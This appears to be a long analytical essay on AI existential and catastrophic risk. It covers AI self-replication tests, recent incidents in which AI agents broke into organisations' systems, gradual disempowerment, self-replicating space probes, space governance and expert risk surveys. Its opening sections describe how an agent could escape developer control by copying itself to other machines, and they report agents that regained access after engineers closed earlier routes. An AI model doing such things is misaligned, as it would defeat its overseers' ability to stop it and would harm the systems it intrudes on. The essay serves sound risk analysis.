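The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end them by stopping the runs. An agent could survive this only by running on machines its developer does not control. The most discussed route is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another computer and runs there. Software needs only an existing computer to do this, whereas a self-replicating machine has to build its own duplicate.

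The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for the skills needed for self-replication with a set of tasks called RepliBench. An agent has to obtain money and computing power, copy a model's files out of a secured system, start the model on a new machine and keep it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates on its self-replication tests of under 5 percent in 2023 and over 60 percent in 2025. The latest results are from the third quarter of 2025, so they do not cover the models involved in the July break-in.

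AISI adds that the skills are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". Its tests use simulated payment processors and cloud companies where possible, whereas a real company may ask for identity documents or notice a suspicious payment. AISI also says that a model that cannot do every component task probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that can do them all may still fail to carry out the whole process.

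An example with invented numbers shows what a rate like 60 percent could mean. If replication takes four stages and an agent has a 60 percent chance of success at each, it completes all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, of its attempts. If each copy makes five attempts before someone shuts it down, it leaves 0.65 successors on average and the copies die out. If each makes ten, it leaves 1.3 and they multiply. Doubling the time it takes to detect a copy can therefore turn a failing replicator into a spreading one, even if the model gets no better. It is a bad sign, then, that the organisations in India never noticed their intruders.

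An agent could also copy only its instructions and memory and use a commercial model over the internet. This takes less skill because the agent does not have to steal or run a model, but the company supplying the model can cut off its access.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk is the risk that many survivable harms will weaken a society until a shock it would once have withstood causes its permanent collapse.

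Suppose a shock severe enough to destroy a healthy society comes on average once in 1,000 years, and one severe enough to destroy a weakened society once in 100 years. Over a century, the chance of collapse is about 10 percent for the healthy society and 63 percent for the weakened one. The shock could be a pandemic or a war unrelated to AI, and historians might attribute the collapse to that alone. But societies also repair themselves, so the argument holds only if damage builds up faster than people fix it, which is hard to establish while the damage is still small.

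*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes several ways this could happen without AI much more advanced than today's. The term "existential risk factor" comes from the philosopher Toby Ord and means something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes one more likely, or makes people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

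They do not grade the evidence for each link in their chains. The grades in this table are judgements, and each row runs from cause to outcome.

| Pathway | Observed | Plausible | Conjectural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Officials treat AI as a contest with other countries | Developers cut corners on safety, and governments neglect other dangers | War or an uncontrollable AI permanently ruins humanity's prospects |
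| Information | Ranking software favours emotional content, and false claims about vaccines spread on social media | Divided legislatures and a distrustful public respond badly to emergencies | A pandemic or climate disaster becomes unrecoverable because of the bad response |
| Surveillance | Democracies and autocracies adopt AI surveillance faster than they regulate it | Governments use it to suppress opposition | A repressive regime becomes worldwide and permanent |
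| Corporate power | Technology companies use their size to resist regulation | Governments lose the ability to regulate them effectively | The resulting bad decisions lead to an existential catastrophe |

A 2021 dispute in Australia is an example of the corporate pathway. When the government proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search service. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, so the case is evidence that the platforms had bargaining power, but not that the government could no longer regulate them.

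The information pathway has the most detailed mechanism. Companies train ranking software to keep people's attention, which leads it to promote content that makes them angry. Angrier voters elect representatives who are less willing to compromise, and laws on pressing dangers fail to pass. Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. Yet Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves write only that social media has "arguably" driven the breakdown of shared understanding in the United States and elsewhere, and the persuasion experiments found that most changes of opinion fade within months.

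They consider relations between states the most important pathway, because tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they examine, while surveillance affects only one. This is a weak way to rank pathways, as they admit, because it counts connections without measuring how strong they are. A single path to permanent tyranny could matter more than five slight increases in other risks. They also leave out most of AI's benefits, such as better responses to pandemics, so they cannot conclude that AI makes extinction more likely on balance.

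How much a risk factor adds also depends on the size of the risk it multiplies. If the chance that a pandemic ends humanity this century is one in 1,000 and misinformation raises that chance by a tenth, misinformation adds one chance in 10,000. Someone can therefore accept every early link in the table and still think the added existential risk is tiny.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on. AI could remove that dependence even if every system did what its owner asked, so people could lose control without any AI escape, war or unusual malice.

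The chain begins when AI replaces human work and judgement. This has been observed for some tasks and is plausible for most if models keep improving. Institutions that need people less then plausibly have less reason to look after them. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they need less tax from their citizens and some ignore their citizens' wishes. But Norway stayed democratic after finding oil, so depending less on citizens does not always lead a government to ignore them, at least in a country that already has strong institutions.

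After that, losses in one area would spread to the others. People whose labour no longer matters would have less money to influence politics, and a government that no longer listened to them would be unlikely to restore their economic position. Each half of this loop is plausible, but it is conjecture that the loop would overpower elections, property rights and protest together. The last step, in which people lose their influence for good, is also conjecture. In Critch's machine economy, a harsher version of the same story, people also lose the air and farmland they need to live.

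The agent incidents provide little evidence about this route. A company could prevent every unauthorised action by its agents and still sell them as replacements for workers and officials. Better evidence would come from tracking whether governments treat people worse as wages make up a smaller share of national income.

### AI as an amplifier

In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the concern about institutions but reject the idea of existential risk from AI. They argue that AI amplifies weaknesses societies already had, and that the remedy is resilience. In 2019, for example, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a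 year. Governments did not pay for it, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan was teaching students that cascading failures could take down most of the internet years before AI agents could attack anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor also count slow damage as a real risk. People who ask a chatbot about the news click through to the original articles far less often than people who use a search engine, which speeds up the decline of journalism. So they agree with Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about many of the early links and disagree mostly about the table's last column.

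The Indian cases fit the amplifier view well. The agents used passwords and settings that organisations had left exposed, which a human intruder could also have found. Fixing such weaknesses protects against both human and AI intruders. The OpenAI case fits less well, because its agents found previously unknown flaws and regained access as soon as engineers had closed the earlier routes. Resisting such agents requires defences that adapt quickly, and those may need AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use a model it could run on its own computers.

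### Whether a dangerous escape is far off

Etzioni argued in 2016 that superintelligence lay beyond the foreseeable horizon. His argument implies that an AI irreversibly escaping human control is too distant a risk to plan for. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, makes a similar objection today. A column in Financial Express reports that he considers such problems a matter of engineering and sees "zero chance" that AI will end the world by 2030. The column adds that Nvidia's sales of computing equipment may influence his view.

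OpenAI's findings give the engineering view some support. The company ran its July tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that adding the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made that assessment itself, testing the monitoring on an incident it had already studied, and METR did not examine the planned remedies.

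Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough at this scale. If it applied evenly, about seven of the 700 attackers would remain. Seven agents might achieve much less than a hundredth of what 700 did, since the group relied on sharing discoveries. But a single agent set up the main message board, and companies are running more agents every month.

Russell responds to the claim that loss of control is distant by saying that control is already failing. This rebuts anyone who denied that agents would ever break out of a test, but an irreversible escape could still be decades away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a scenario between the two. In September 2026 he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the whole internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.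 That would meet California's threshold for a catastrophe but would not be existential. Narayanan and Kapoor find the wording somewhat exaggerated but say the possibility deserves study.

Amodei's forecast is about what a swarm *could* do, so a year in which no swarm does it would not refute the forecast. Tests of newer models against realistic copies of the internet's infrastructure would be more informative. How close models are to escaping is irrelevant to gradual disempowerment. For that risk, people would need to know when their loss of influence becomes too hard to reverse, and nobody has a method for estimating that date.

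## Self-replicating space probes

A self-replicating probe, unlike software that copies itself, would have to make its own computers, engines, mining equipment and fuel. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the proposal to 1974, when Michael Arbib raised it while discussing what progress in AI might mean for contact between civilisations. Most later work also comes from people who study extraterrestrial intelligence. They usually ask why no alien probes are here, and consider only in passing what human probes might do.

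### Von Neumann's logic

An old argument holds that no machine can copy itself. To build a duplicate, it would need a complete description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann found a way out, which was to use the description twice. His machine has four parts:

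- a constructor, *A*, which builds whatever machine a description specifies
- a copier, *B*, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, *C*, which runs the other two in the right order
- a description, *D*, which covers *A*, *B* and *C* but not *D* itself

The controller first has the constructor read *D* and build a new *A*, *B* and *C*. It then has the copier duplicate *D*, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on. This produces a second complete machine, and because *D* is copied directly, it doesn't need to contain a description of itself. Living cells do much the same when they read their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it for their offspring.

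NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes two versions of a self-replicating machine. In the informal version, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the part specified in the instructions, and throws it back if not. The rigorous version treats a machine as a pattern on an endless chequerboard, where each square can be in any of 29 states. Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) gives the size of one such pattern as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of instructions 150,000 squares long, which makes the instructions almost five times as large as the machine they describe.

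Von Neumann's result concerns logic and assumes that the machine's parts are already available. It also implies that a constructor will build whatever its description specifies, including things its makers never wanted. The NASA report compares this to a viral infection, in which a cell carries out the virus's instructions until it bursts.

### Two designs from 1980

The NASA team wanted to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would use local material to grow into a factory and then build more factories. Their main difficulty was closure, the system's ability to supply every material, part and assembly technique it needs. Near-closure would be enough on the Moon, because if a factory could make 99 of every 100 tons of its successor, people on Earth could ship the last ton. A probe around another star could not be resupplied this way, so the missing ton would stop it from replicating.

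Robert Freitas, who also edited the NASA report, designed a probe for that harder case. He started from Daedalus, a British study of an uncrewed ship that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light years away. His version, REPRO, weighs 10.7 million tonnes at launch, about 94 percent of it fuel. It takes four years to reach 12 percent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 and brakes for another four. It then lands a 443-tonne seed on a small moon of a giant planet.

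For the next 500 years the seed's robots make more robots, until they have a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory then takes another 500 years to build one new probe. It processes nearly four tonnes of ore a second, while balloons in the planet's atmosphere collect fuel for fusion engines. Building the factory first is faster because the original seed, working alone, would need 390,000 years to build a probe.

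Freitas meant the design to show that such a probe is plausible, not to serve as a blueprint, and he assumed technology about ten times better than that of 1980. Some of his estimates assume that the hardest problem has already been solved. For instance, he calculates how many robots the factory needs to make and assemble parts by replacing each human worker with a one-tonne robot that works at the same rate, although nobody in 1980 knew how to build such a robot.

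### How fast the copies could spread

If every probe makes two new ones, the newest generation doubles each time. After 37 doublings, it contains about 137 billion probes (2³⁷), more than one for each of 100 billion stars. At Freitas's pace of roughly 1,050 years per generation, that would take about 39,000 years if distance didn't matter.

Distance limits how quickly probes could fill the Galaxy, however fast they multiply. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need a million years to cross it. Stopping to replicate adds time. A lineage of probes that flies ten light years at a time and spends 1,000 years copying itself at each stop would need 10,000 hops and 11 million years. With hops of 1,000 light years, it would need 1.1 million years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation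 Bandwidth* (2011) cites earlier estimates of 4 million to 300 million years to fill the Galaxy. The longest is about 3 percent of the Galaxy's age.

Around 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that humans are alone. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), he reasoned that self-replicating probes are so logical and economical that any advanced civilisation would build them, yet none are here. Carl Sagan and William Newman objected that exponential growth would let a single probe turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. They thought a prudent civilisation would therefore never build one.

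Sagan and Newman's objection concerns probes that never stop replicating. At REPRO's launch mass, probes would need about 106 doublings to use up a galaxy of roughly 10⁴² kilograms, and some 70 of those would come after there was already one probe per star. Growth would slow long before the end, because only probes at the edge of the settled region would find fresh material. A builder could also program each probe to stop after making two copies, but Sagan and Newman were right that the result depends on that instruction surviving in every copy. Tipler's argument is stronger in another respect, because it needs only one civilisation to launch probes, whereas theirs needs every civilisation to refrain.

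### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, extend the calculation to other galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task people can perform can also be automated. They infer from the first assumption that a replicator might weigh 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, since an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, roughly the mass of Freitas's seed.

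The energy to launch the probes comes from solar collectors made by dismantling Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use the power to mine metal, which they make into collectors and launch into orbit around the sun. The new collectors power more mining. If it takes five years to turn mined material into a working collector, the whole planet is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The finished swarm delivers a third of the sun's output to launchers that accelerate the probes, so the probes carry fuel only for braking.

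| Braking engine | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80 percent | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title is thus how long the launchers would need the swarm's whole output in the fusion case. It leaves out the 31 years at Mercury and the time needed to invent the technology. It also depends on the 30-gram replicator, for which no design exists. Armstrong and Sandberg can ignore the difference between six hours and 11,400 years because both are short compared with the age of the universe, but the difference matters to anyone deciding what to worry about this century.

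"Eternity in Six Hours", by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, names its assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of its plan. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The paper calculates that about 31 probes must set out for one to arrive, and rounds this up to 40. But the number grows exponentially with the density of dust. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, the same formula would require about 740 trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies.

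### What AI would do

One of AI's two jobs in these plans is to run the probe. An exchange of messages with Barnard's star takes 12 years, so people on Earth could not direct or repair a mine there. Freitas wanted computers that could pick a suitable moon, manage a factory for centuries, cope with emergencies and even show "lateral thinking and intuition". The reviews cited in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) found that the main obstacles were too little computing power and immature AI. Computing power and AI have both improved a great deal since then, but running a refinery that nobody can visit is still far harder than running software in a data centre.

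AI could also do the engineering beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If so, a probe that human engineers would finish in 2300 might be ready this century. The robot factories that Davidson and Hadshar describe would build more factories on Earth, so they would supply much of the machinery that a self-replicating probe needs.

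In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) thinks that a probe needs an AI that is capable but constrained from doing wider harm. He doubts that today's language models could grow into such a system, since they learn from text and don't sense or move anything. He finds combining neural networks with explicit symbols more promising. The constraint would have to be far more reliable than anything AI companies have now. OpenAI could end its agents' attack on Hugging Face by stopping the test runs, but a probe's builders would have no equivalent way to stop it.

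### How probes could do harm

A probe's goal may be mistaken, or it may be imposed on others. Seemingly harmless instructions to copy itself twice and survey the planets may not cover what to do about a moon with microbes under its ice, and every copy would inherit the omission. A goal can also be what its designers intended and still be an imposition on everyone else. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that, as energy becomes more plentiful, small groups such as religious movements or space enthusiasts could launch probes on their own. Freitas asks whether a probe may use another star system's material at all. He calculates that a single probe would take a negligible share, but adds that people on Earth would probably try to destroy an alien probe that landed near Jupiter without permission.

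*Copying errors.* REPRO needs a description of about nine trillion bits, which it keeps in six separate stores, three of them buried on the far side of the moon. To read a bit, the computer compares two stores and consults a third if they disagree. How well this works depends on how reliable the hardware is. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping per generation, the computer misreads one bit about every 37,000 generations. If the chance is one in a million, it misreads about 27 bits every generation.

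The biologist Axel Kowald made a different argument, about hardware, in 2015. He argued that a constructor with slightly inaccurate parts builds a slightly less accurate constructor, and that these errors compound until the copies stop working. On his account, every civilisation's probes die out within a small region around it. Error-correcting codes don't solve this problem, because a machine that can't follow a description precisely will make errors even if the description is perfect. Frequent inspection might solve it. Freitas's design includes robots that test each part against its specification, and a machine could recalibrate its instruments against physical constants, such as the wavelength of light from a given atom, which are the same everywhere. *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022) also re-examines the claim that such machines must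 fail after a certain number of generations.

If Kowald is right, the probes are a waste of money and not much of a danger. The dangerous errors are the rare ones that leave copying intact and change something else. The NASA report notes that a machine that neglected its other tasks to reproduce would soon have the most descendants. An order to stop after two copies is especially vulnerable to this, since any probe that lost the order would outbreed those that kept it. Freitas estimates that significant evolution would take about a million generations, or a billion years, far longer than it takes to explore the Galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg's approach leaves even less time for evolution, because probes launched directly at their targets need only two or three generations to reach nearly every star. However, a single error is enough for a probe to lose the stopping order.

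*Use as a weapon.* Ellery argues that civilisations which know nothing about one another face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which the rational choice is a "Berserker" strategy of destroying the other side first. This assumes that each side gains by striking, which is doubtful when neither knows where the other is or whether it exists. Armstrong and Sandberg also point out that such probes would take few resources to station everywhere and would rarely overlook anyone, so humanity's survival is some evidence that none exist. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people could only find themselves in a place that the probes had missed.

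The launcher poses a more concrete danger, which does not depend on replication. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, one five-kilogram antimatter probe leaves the launcher with 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to about 650 megatons of TNT, or 13 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Whoever owned a machine that could launch billions of these probes would have a weapon they could use against everyone else in the solar system, whatever the probes were for.

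Whoever launched probes first could reach the most resources, and could leave machines behind to keep others out, which Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes". They argue that even a civilisation with no use for the universe might occupy it for fear that someone else would. How much it would matter to lose distant galaxies this way depends on the moral value of settling them in future. The same plan would also claim sunlight that now reaches the Earth. A swarm that completely surrounded the sun at Mercury's distance would leave the Earth in darkness, so its builders would have to decide how much light to let through.

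### What the empty sky shows

The absence of visible probes, part of the puzzle known as the Fermi paradox, is the only evidence from outside Earth. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) considers it compelling at first sight, because probes could long outlive the species that sent them. But the paper argues that if probes face the same hazards as living things, their numbers may grow far more slowly than exponentially, so it is "by no means a given" that any should have arrived.

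*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues, by contrast, that once a civilisation can run automated industry away from its home planet, spreading takes so few resources and is so useful that at least some civilisations would do it. They would spread quietly, using small probes and local computing instead of building empires. The paper concludes that old, stable civilisations of this kind probably never arose close enough to reach the solar system. Its premise of quiet expansion partly undermines that conclusion, because the quieter the expansion, the less anyone can infer from seeing no sign of it.

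People have barely searched for such probes. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) notes that watching the whole solar system is probably easier than watching millions of stars, and that surveys of passing objects could set firm upper limits on the number of probes. Ellery suggests looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to other elements, which nuclear reactors built from lunar material would have left, but he expects traces of asteroid mining to look natural.

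If there are no alien probes in the solar system, it may be because nobody else exists, because builders show restraint, or because the machines are harder and more expensive to make than they look. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, also mentions the last two explanations. Only the difficulty of making them would make human probes less likely. If humans are alone, the absence of alien probes is not evidence that humans couldn't build their own.

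### The case for acting early

The case for setting rules before the first launch depends on four claims: that self-replicating probes are feasible, that they could come soon, that a launch cannot be undone, and that people can influence it now. If each claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 6 percent.

The case for feasibility rests mostly on life, which shows that matter can organise itself into things that copy themselves, and on von Neumann's proof that there is no logical obstacle. The objection is closure, the requirement that a probe be able to make all of its own parts. Bacteria contain no computer chips and replicate in surroundings that suit them, whereas a probe would need chips, which take thousands of specialised suppliers to make on Earth. According to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*,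 the only self-replicating hardware in 2020 was systems that assemble themselves from ready-made parts. These difficulties suggest a long delay rather than impossibility.

Ellery gives the boldest timeline. He calls self-replication a near-term capability that may arrive before interstellar engines, and cites an expectation that those engines will be practical within half a century. He directs a research centre devoted to self-replication, so he knows the engineering well but also has reasons to be optimistic about it. Armstrong and Sandberg, who are not pessimistic about technology, assume only that self-replicators and AI will be available "over the next few millennia". Forty-six years after Freitas's paper, nobody has demonstrated even a complete lunar seed. The best argument for an early date is that AI might do the research, and that argument depends more on progress in AI than on progress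 in spacecraft.

Whether a launch is irrecoverable depends on the probe's speed. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed takes 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light years away. A radio correction could be sent up to 900 years after launch and still arrive in time, and a pursuer at half light speed could leave up to 800 years after launch. REPRO would then spend another 1,000 years on a moon at a known location, which would leave more time to intervene. At 99 percent of light speed, the trip takes 101 years, and a correction must be sent within about one year. Builders could keep some control by choosing slow probes that accept new orders, but a probe that obeys messages from home may also obey forged ones. The NASA report raises this danger in its questions about how a lunar complex could resist false signals and software viruses.

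The hardest claim to defend is that people today can usefully influence how self-replicating probes are used. If the first launch is 300 years away and a treaty takes 30 years, people have 270 years before they need to start, and those who come later will know far more about the machines. An early rule may also be a bad one that later generations can't escape. A guest on a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours countered that all humans still live on one planet or just above it, and may be unable to agree on anything once they disperse. This would justify settling some questions before dispersal, but it doesn't show that dispersal is near.

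### Rules for space

The main existing law, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, prohibits countries from claiming the Moon, planets or any other part of space as territory, whether by declaration, use or occupation. It also bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from celestial bodies. Governments are responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorise those activities and provide "continuing supervision". They must also avoid harmful contamination and consult one another before activities that could seriously interfere with another country's.

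The treaty doesn't mention self-replicating machines, but some of its rules would still apply. Its requirement of continuing supervision looks impossible to meet for a probe designed to work unsupervised. Its ban on territorial claims is of limited use because governments disagree about whether it covers extracted material. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States has promoted since 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim. On that reading, a company could perhaps take Mercury apart without claiming to own it. Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

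MacAskill and Moorhouse include races to grab resources beyond Earth among the "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress could bring, meaning developments that force hard-to-reverse decisions. Moorhouse had already argued in *Space governance* (2022) that work on governing space is especially tractable, because private interest in space is growing while international rules lag behind. He lists sharing resources, controlling arms, limiting debris and avoiding premature decisions as areas to work on. Most of these would be worth working on even if nobody ever built a replicating probe, which partly answers the objection about timing.

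The last item on his list conflicts with the others, because a treaty that divides up the solar system is a premature decision. To avoid this, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that governments delay decisions about space and make new global arrangements explicitly temporary. One form it considers is an agreement that takes effect only under a stated condition, such as the start of an AI-driven surge in research or a space economy equal to 1 percent of the Earth's. The rules could cover launches into orbit, resources within the solar system or resources beyond it.

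This kind of trigger suits a danger whose date nobody knows, because it requires little of countries if the condition never occurs. But the 1 percent threshold works only if countries have agreed on the rules before they reach it. If automated industry in space doubled every year, the rate that Davidson and Hadshar expect at first for robots on Earth, it would grow from 1 percent of the size of today's world economy to its full size in under seven years. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which also deals with resources outside any country's territory, took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to come into force.

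## How far the probability estimates can be trusted

Researchers have asked specialists and forecasters how likely most AI dangers are, but no major survey covers self-replicating probes. The answers range from about 0.1 percent to more than 20 percent, partly because the respondents disagree about AI and partly because they were asked about harms of different sizes over different periods.

### The Delphi study

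*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI risks. The study recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these specialists, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025, before the break-ins of 2026.

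The study covered 24 risks, and participants rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

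Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was above 10 percent for five risks and at least 5 percent for all 24. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
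|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

These headings only loosely match the cases of persuasion, chemical weapons, industrial harm and loss of control. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware, autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens as well as help with a nerve agent. Chemical weapons probably account for very little of the 21 percent, since the worst chemical attack on civilians in recent history killed about 5,000 people. "Dangerous capabilities" includes both misuse and loss of control. A separate heading for AI that pursues its own goals is closer to loss of control, and the panel gave it about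 17 percent, or 9 percent with mitigations.

"False information" covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently. Deliberate propaganda comes under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which the panel put at 5 to 10 percent with mitigations. The panel put environmental harm at 12 percent with mitigations, but that category covers data centres and hardware, not the extra oil that AI may help companies find. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives 17 percent for environmental harm under business as usual. That figure may be unreliable, because the article misreports which risk participants most often named as a top concern.

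The study can't measure concern about space probes at all, because its window closes in 2030.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Their threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high as California's, but their threshold for financial losses is only 100 times as high.

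The definition's financial threshold for catastrophe is much easier to meet than the others. If $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each life is worth $100,000. The US Department of Transportation has valued a prevented death at more than $13 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to about 7,500 deaths. Hurricane Katrina caused roughly $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so it would count as a catastrophe. At the other extreme, Saeri and colleagues admit that the harm from permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million.

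They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. The higher threshold is still ambiguous. The question, as reproduced in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years. This wording doesn't specify whether to add up losses over the five years or count only a single disaster. One participant, writing about scams, referred to "the catastrophic $20B level". The scale has no such level, but $20 billion a year for five years comes to $100 billion, so this person was probably adding up losses over the whole period. Someone who imagined a single disaster would give a much lower probability. The wording also doesn't specify whether to count all the harm AI does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it,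 which another participant asked about.

News coverage made the answers sound more alarming than they were. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the panel put the chance of dangerous AI weapons skills, or of widespread harm "that could kill millions", at one in five. But a participant who expected cybercrime to cause $150 billion in losses and no deaths would have raised the weapons figure as much as one who expected a pandemic.

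The ranking can also understate catastrophic risks because it uses average severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that this measure scores outcomes from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and weights each score by its probability. A risk with equal chances of substantial harm (3) and severe harm (4) therefore scores 3.5, while one with a 60 percent chance of catastrophe that is otherwise negligible scores 3.4 and ranks lower. Something similar happened in the real results. AI pursuing its own goals had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, about 17 percent compared with 12.8 percent, but only false information made the top five. The scale also gives human extinction the same score as a loss of $100 billion, since both count as 5.

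The probabilities of the individual risks also can't simply be added together, because the categories overlap and a single event could belong to several of them. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. With overlap, the experts' answers are compatible with a figure as low as 21.5 percent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining them.

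### Who answered

The researchers found participants through their own database of experts, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They could track responses only for the first two routes, through which 163 of 826 invited people completed the survey. People who think AI poses little danger are less likely to make a career of studying it, and probably less likely to answer. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications, so the researchers selected them for experience but not for accuracy.

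Participants rated only risks in their own fields, so comparing two risks often means comparing the ratings of two different groups. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, against 163 for lack of transparency. A separate question, open to all 272, asked which three risks worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8 percent, but people's overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with twentieth when ranked by severity.

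Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Yet they also argue that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, citing guidelines for American dams. Dam engineers can check their estimates against a long history of failures, but nobody has yet checked whether events that AI risk specialists rate as 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time.

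### Estimates of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people spent four months of 2022 estimating the chances of various disasters, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The median specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but on most risks it did not.

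The Delphi panel run by Saeri and colleagues put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 percent. The comparable forecasts they found ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, at least 60 times lower. These forecasts don't contradict the panel's estimate, because they counted an event as a catastrophe only if it caused 800 million deaths, and no financial loss could qualify.

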